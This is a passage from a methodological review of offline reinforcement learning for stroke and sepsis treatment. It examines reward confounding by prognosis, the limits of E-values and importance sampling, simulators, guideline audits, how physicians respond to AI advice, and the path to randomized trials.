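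Rhee first tried five families of algorithms with the same reward: CQL, two other cautious methods, a Decision Transformer and imitation. None showed an improvement over physicians. Rhee then compared different rewards, mainly using CQL with a penalty strength α of 4. The standard reward was based mostly on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A second version also penalized deterioration within 72 hours.

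Rhee then removed baseline prognosis from the reward. A model predicted each patient's disability from 743 variables that excluded treatment, and explained 70% of the variation. The new reward counted only the difference between actual and predicted disability. The table shows the FQE value of the learned policy minus that of the physicians:

| Reward | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
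| With penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from the outcome only | –0.0065 | –0.011 to –0.002 |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | –0.002 to 0.007 |
| One-year outcome (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| One-year outcome, prognosis removed | –0.0004 | –0.005 to 0.004 |

The gain of 0.0101 was statistically significant (p = 0.0002), but not after prognosis was removed from both parts of the reward (p = 0.291). The original gain was also only about 6% of the smallest difference that matters clinically, which is one point on the disability scale, or 0.167 here.

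### How a reward can carry confounding

The outcome after three months depends on how ill patients were on arrival as well as how well treatment worked, so an evaluation may overrate a policy if the treatments it recommends happened to go to patients with a good prognosis. Rhee calls this problem reward-embedded confounding.

In a hypothetical example, two drugs have the same effect. Of 1,000 patients, half are mildly ill and have a 90% chance of a good recovery, and half are severely ill and have a 50% chance. Physicians give drug A to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, and drug B to the rest. As a result, 82% of patients on drug A recover well, compared with 58% on drug B. An evaluation model that ignores severity would estimate a good recovery rate of 82% for a policy of giving everyone drug A, compared with 70% under the physicians.

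Subtracting each patient's expected recovery from their result removes the apparent gain of 12 points. Mild patients then average 0.90 – 0.90 = 0 and severe patients 0.50 – 0.50 = 0, whichever drug they received, so both drugs score zero.

This example also reveals something puzzling in Rhee's result. If the evaluation model had used severity properly, it would have found no gain with either reward. Subtracting a prediction that depends only on the patient's condition on arrival, x₀, shifts the value of every policy by the same amount:

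$$V^{\pi}_{\text{new}}=V^{\pi}_{\text{old}}+\frac{\gamma}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat f(x_0)\bigr]$$

Here f̂ is the predicted disability, and dividing by 6 puts it on the reward's scale. The last term doesn't depend on π, so it cancels in the difference between two policies' values. The correction should therefore have left the gain of a given policy unchanged.

One reason it didn't may be that FQE failed to account fully for severity, which fits Rhee's explanation. But the comparison also changed other things. Rhee trained a policy for each reward, so the scores in the table aren't all for the same policy. The standard reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery, which the corrected one lacked. The result is good evidence that the improvement was fragile, but weaker evidence that prognosis alone produced it. The third row supports this reading, because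 the learned policy looked significantly worse than the physicians under a partly corrected reward.

Rhee also checked the result without reinforcement learning, by fitting separate outcome models to patients who did and did not receive statins. Removing prognosis reduced the apparent benefit of statins by 75%, and by 90% among patients who could realistically have been treated either way. Among all patients, a small benefit of about 0.05 points on the disability scale remained. A direct analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes in any of three treatment comparisons.

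### Why the E-value gave false reassurance

The gain of 0.0101 came with an E-value of 18.37. An E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, is the smallest strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the severity example without the severity column, 80% of untreated and 67% of treated patients survived, a ratio of 1.19, which gives an E-value of about 1.7. Severe illness was four times as common among treated patients, and untreated mild patients survived 2.25 times as often as untreated severe ones. Both ratios exceed 1.7, so severity is strong enough to explain the result.

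Rhee explains that an E-value concerns only factors missing from the records, even when it is 18.37, which seems almost impossible to explain away on this scale. Severity on arrival was in the records and entered the calculation through the reward, so a test for hidden factors would not detect it.

A simpler objection to the E-value of 18 is that it mainly measures how consistent the gain was across training runs. A difference in policy value is not a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. Treating the runs as more independent raises the E-value to 36 or even 302, although the gain stays at 0.0101. Rhee describes the conversion as non-standard and likely to overstate the risk ratio. For comparison, a rise in survival from 70% to 71% has an E-value of only 1.13, and an improvement that small can't be robust to confounding, however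 precise the estimate.

### Few patients left to judge by

Rhee relied on FQE because importance sampling had almost no usable data. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 of 44,894 patients, even though there were only two decisions. This was mainly because the policy often recommended an anticoagulant without a statin, a treatment physicians prescribed to only 2.5% of patients. The largest weight was close to 10¹⁵, which implies a propensity far too small to establish from a dataset of this size.

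A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from the FQE estimate by 0.055, eight times the 0.0069 gain it was meant to confirm. Across about 450 training runs, the learner's own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as the FQE estimates. Rhee calls FQE the least problematic method here, but that does not show that it is reliable.

Rhee turns these lessons into a six-step checklist: an FQE estimate, an effective sample size of at least 10% of the dataset, an E-value, a test with prognosis removed from the reward, confirmation by methods other than reinforcement learning, and stable results across subgroups. The dexmedetomidine study discussed earlier fails the second step, with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 stays (about 0.1%). The policy limited to "eligible" treatments passes it, with 437 out of 2,995 (about 15%). But the threshold is only a convention, and 10% of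 a small dataset may still be too few patients.

No other group had validated the checklist, and the study itself has clear limits:

- All the patients came from one registry of specialist hospitals that followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement.
- Between the two decisions, 98.3% of the recorded variables barely changed, so this was close to a single decision and a poor test of learning over time.
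- The drugs mainly prevent further strokes, which disability after three months measures only indirectly.
- About 4,900 patients had no three-month outcome, and they were more severely ill on arrival.

The finding shows that a gain can disappear under a reasonable change to the reward, even when the dataset is large, the p-value is tiny and the E-value is high. Offline learning might still improve stroke care elsewhere.

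### Simulators with known outcomes

A simulator lets researchers run a policy and observe what happens, so they can also test the methods used to evaluate policies. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick built EpiCare (2024) to do this with simulated patients who need treatment over several visits. They tested five offline learning methods and five evaluation methods. The learned policies could improve on standard care when trained on a lot of data, but not when trained on the smaller datasets typical of medicine. Several standard evaluation methods also performed poorly, even though the researchers controlled everything about the patients.

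*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) builds a simulator from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, with 716 patient states and the usual 25 treatments. In this simulator, a random policy and the clinicians' estimated policy both achieve 78% survival, while the best possible policy achieves 88%.

The simulated clinician gives each treatment as often as real clinicians did in the same state, but without the bedside information they had, so its result doesn't show that clinicians do no better than chance. The 88% is the best result if the recorded frequencies are the true probabilities. Some of it comes from chance variation in the records, so it doesn't show that an algorithm could save another 10% of patients.

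The simulator also can't detect when a policy chooses a harmful treatment that is rare in the data. If a treatment has 20 or fewer records in a state, too few to estimate its effect, the simulator assigns it the average effect of the common treatments there. In the example of three doses, four patients received the high dose. A simulator built this way would assign that dose the average of the other two survival rates, or 71%, when the true rate is 50%. Choudhary and colleagues say their design limits the simulator to reasonable treatments, and they warn against using it to guide medical practice. It is useful for comparing algorithms, but an algorithm's success in it is weak evidence that its recommendations are safe.

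Different simulators can also give conflicting results for the same hospital. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) also tested sepsis policies in a simulation based on MIMIC-III data, and the random policy scored far below the clinicians. It used a discount factor of 0.7, which emphasises short-term effects. A reward 17 steps ahead, the average record length in its training data, counts for only 0.2% of its full value. A policy could therefore score well on this measure and have little effect on survival.

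The risk is greater when one model both chooses the treatment and predicts the result. *EHR-MPC* (2026) plans sepsis treatment with a digital twin, and one of its two evaluations simulates patients with the same model. If the twin wrongly predicts that a dose is harmless, the program will recommend the dose and the simulation will then show that it worked. The paper acknowledges that such results depend on the accuracy of the simulation. A second model, trained on another hospital's records, would provide a more independent check, although it could share the same confounding.

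### Audits against clinical guidelines

Some studies measure how closely a policy agrees with clinicians. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports this agreement for its sepsis policies because its developers could not test the policies on live patients. But a policy that agrees perfectly with clinicians can't improve on their decisions, and a disagreement could be either an improvement or a dangerous error.

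Guideline audits, such as Ren and Liao's counterfactual clinical audits, check a policy against a standard from outside the records. They can therefore expose a harmful pattern copied from clinicians, even when the policy scores well in fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

Passing an audit is much weaker evidence, because these audits check how doses change with a patient's measurements, not whether the doses are too high throughout. All three policies in the vasopressor comparison above would pass a test of whether the dose rises as blood pressure falls. An audit also covers only the situations its designers thought of, and it is no longer an independent test if they adjust the policy until it passes.

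A good policy can also fail an audit against guidelines. Lactate sometimes stays high because a damaged liver clears it slowly, and more vasopressor may not help such a patient. Guidelines change too. The 2018 update in Rhee's study widened the use of newer anticoagulants, so a policy that recommended them more widely a year earlier might have failed an audit against the old rules. Learning from records is worthwhile partly because guidelines leave many individual decisions open, but any improvement that contradicts the guidelines would fail a strict audit.

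A failed audit should stop deployment until clinicians have examined the patients concerned and can explain why the policy departs from the guideline. Ren and Liao argue in their conference abstract that audits should be a necessary standard for medical reinforcement learning. That is reasonable if they mean that every policy must be audited, but too strict if they mean that every policy must agree with the guideline.

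Besides changing one patient's measurements, Zhao's fourth step varies the definition of a good outcome, the assumed strength of hidden confounding, the mix of patients and the hospital's resources. The result should describe the conditions under which the policy remains acceptable. For instance, a policy might be acceptable only in patients without liver disease, and only while a nurse can check blood pressure every hour.

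### What physicians do with the advice

In practice, a physician decides whether to follow each recommendation, so patients receive a mixture of the policy's choices and the physician's own. Even a perfect estimate of the policy's value would not measure the value of this mixture.

*Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for the American Medical Informatics Association's November 2026 symposium, reports a randomized experiment in which 228 critical care physicians made decisions about six written cases. The experiment used three designs for presenting information from an AI system. The AI advice did not significantly affect decision quality, but it moved decisions towards the system's recommendations. Physicians found it easier to adapt and improve poor advice when the system presented it directly and with fewer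 options.

This result weakens the common assurance that a physician will catch the policy's mistakes. In the severity example, when severity is unrecorded, the learned policy wrongly treats nobody, which gives 65% survival compared with the clinicians' 73.5%. If physicians followed the policy in half of the cases where they would have decided differently, regardless of severity, survival would fall to about 69%. More than 40 additional patients in every 1,000 would die, even though physicians had overruled half of the bad advice.

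Written cases can't reproduce the working conditions of a night shift, and the experiment measured decisions rather than patient outcomes. But a hospital could cheaply run a similar experiment before deployment and include some recommendations known to be wrong. Zhao also recommends recording how the system presents its advice, how quickly physicians respond and how often they override it.

### From external validation to a trial

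The policy from the OVISS study is one of the stronger candidates for a clinical trial. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in JAMA, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) studied when clinicians should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. This question is narrower than choosing among 25 treatments every four hours, so the records contain more evidence about each option.

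Researchers learned a rule for when to start vasopressin from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while clinicians did so in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 when clinicians started it). After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment resembled the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

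Testing at so many hospitals makes it unlikely that the rule depends on one hospital's habits, but it doesn't remove a confounder that operates everywhere. If clinicians across the country add vasopressin late when they have unrecorded reasons to expect a poor outcome, the same bias will appear in every dataset. With the usual approximation for common outcomes, an odds ratio of 0.81 has an E-value of about 1.5, so a fairly modest hidden factor could explain the association. The difference between 87% and 31% also means that a hospital following the rule would treat many patients differently from how its clinicians do now, and only a randomized trial could establish whether that helps.

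A hospital can first run a silent trial, in which the system receives live data and produces recommendations that the treating clinicians don't see. This shows whether laboratory results arrive in time, how often the policy recommends unusual treatment and whether specialists reviewing its advice consider it dangerous. The trial can't show whether patients would benefit from the policy, because they still receive the treatment their clinicians choose.

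A randomized trial compares patients whose clinicians receive the policy's advice with patients whose clinicians don't. Randomization should make severe illness and decisions to switch to comfort care about equally common in both groups at the start, even if nobody records them. Physicians may apply what they learn from the advice to patients in the other group, so randomizing whole wards or hospitals can be better, although it usually requires more patients.

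The trial size needed depends heavily on how often physicians follow the advice. In the severity example, treating everyone would raise survival from 73.5% to 77.5%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 1,800 patients per group. If physicians adopt only half of the changes, the difference shrinks to 2 percentage points and the trial needs about 7,400 per group. Detecting Rhee's final estimate of 0.0025 would take roughly 200,000 per group, more than the entire registry, which is another sign that the effect would matter little to patients.

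Zhao's review of the literature through 2025 describes prospective evaluations as scarce. Rapid randomization is more common in mobile health, where an app can vary its messages many times a day at little risk. It isn't suitable for septic shock, where a wrong dose can kill. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) described bedside support from reinforcement learning as still far from reality.

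A policy still needs checking after a successful trial. When Rhee trained CQL on stroke patients from before the 2018 guideline change, its choices matched only 65.4% of the treatments that later patients received. A deployed policy can become outdated in the same way, so Zhao recommends monitoring treatments, outcomes and overrides, with the option of returning to the previous practice. Retraining on newer records is harder once physicians follow the policy, because those records partly contain its own decisions. A hospital therefore needs to record what the system recommended and what the physician would have done without it.
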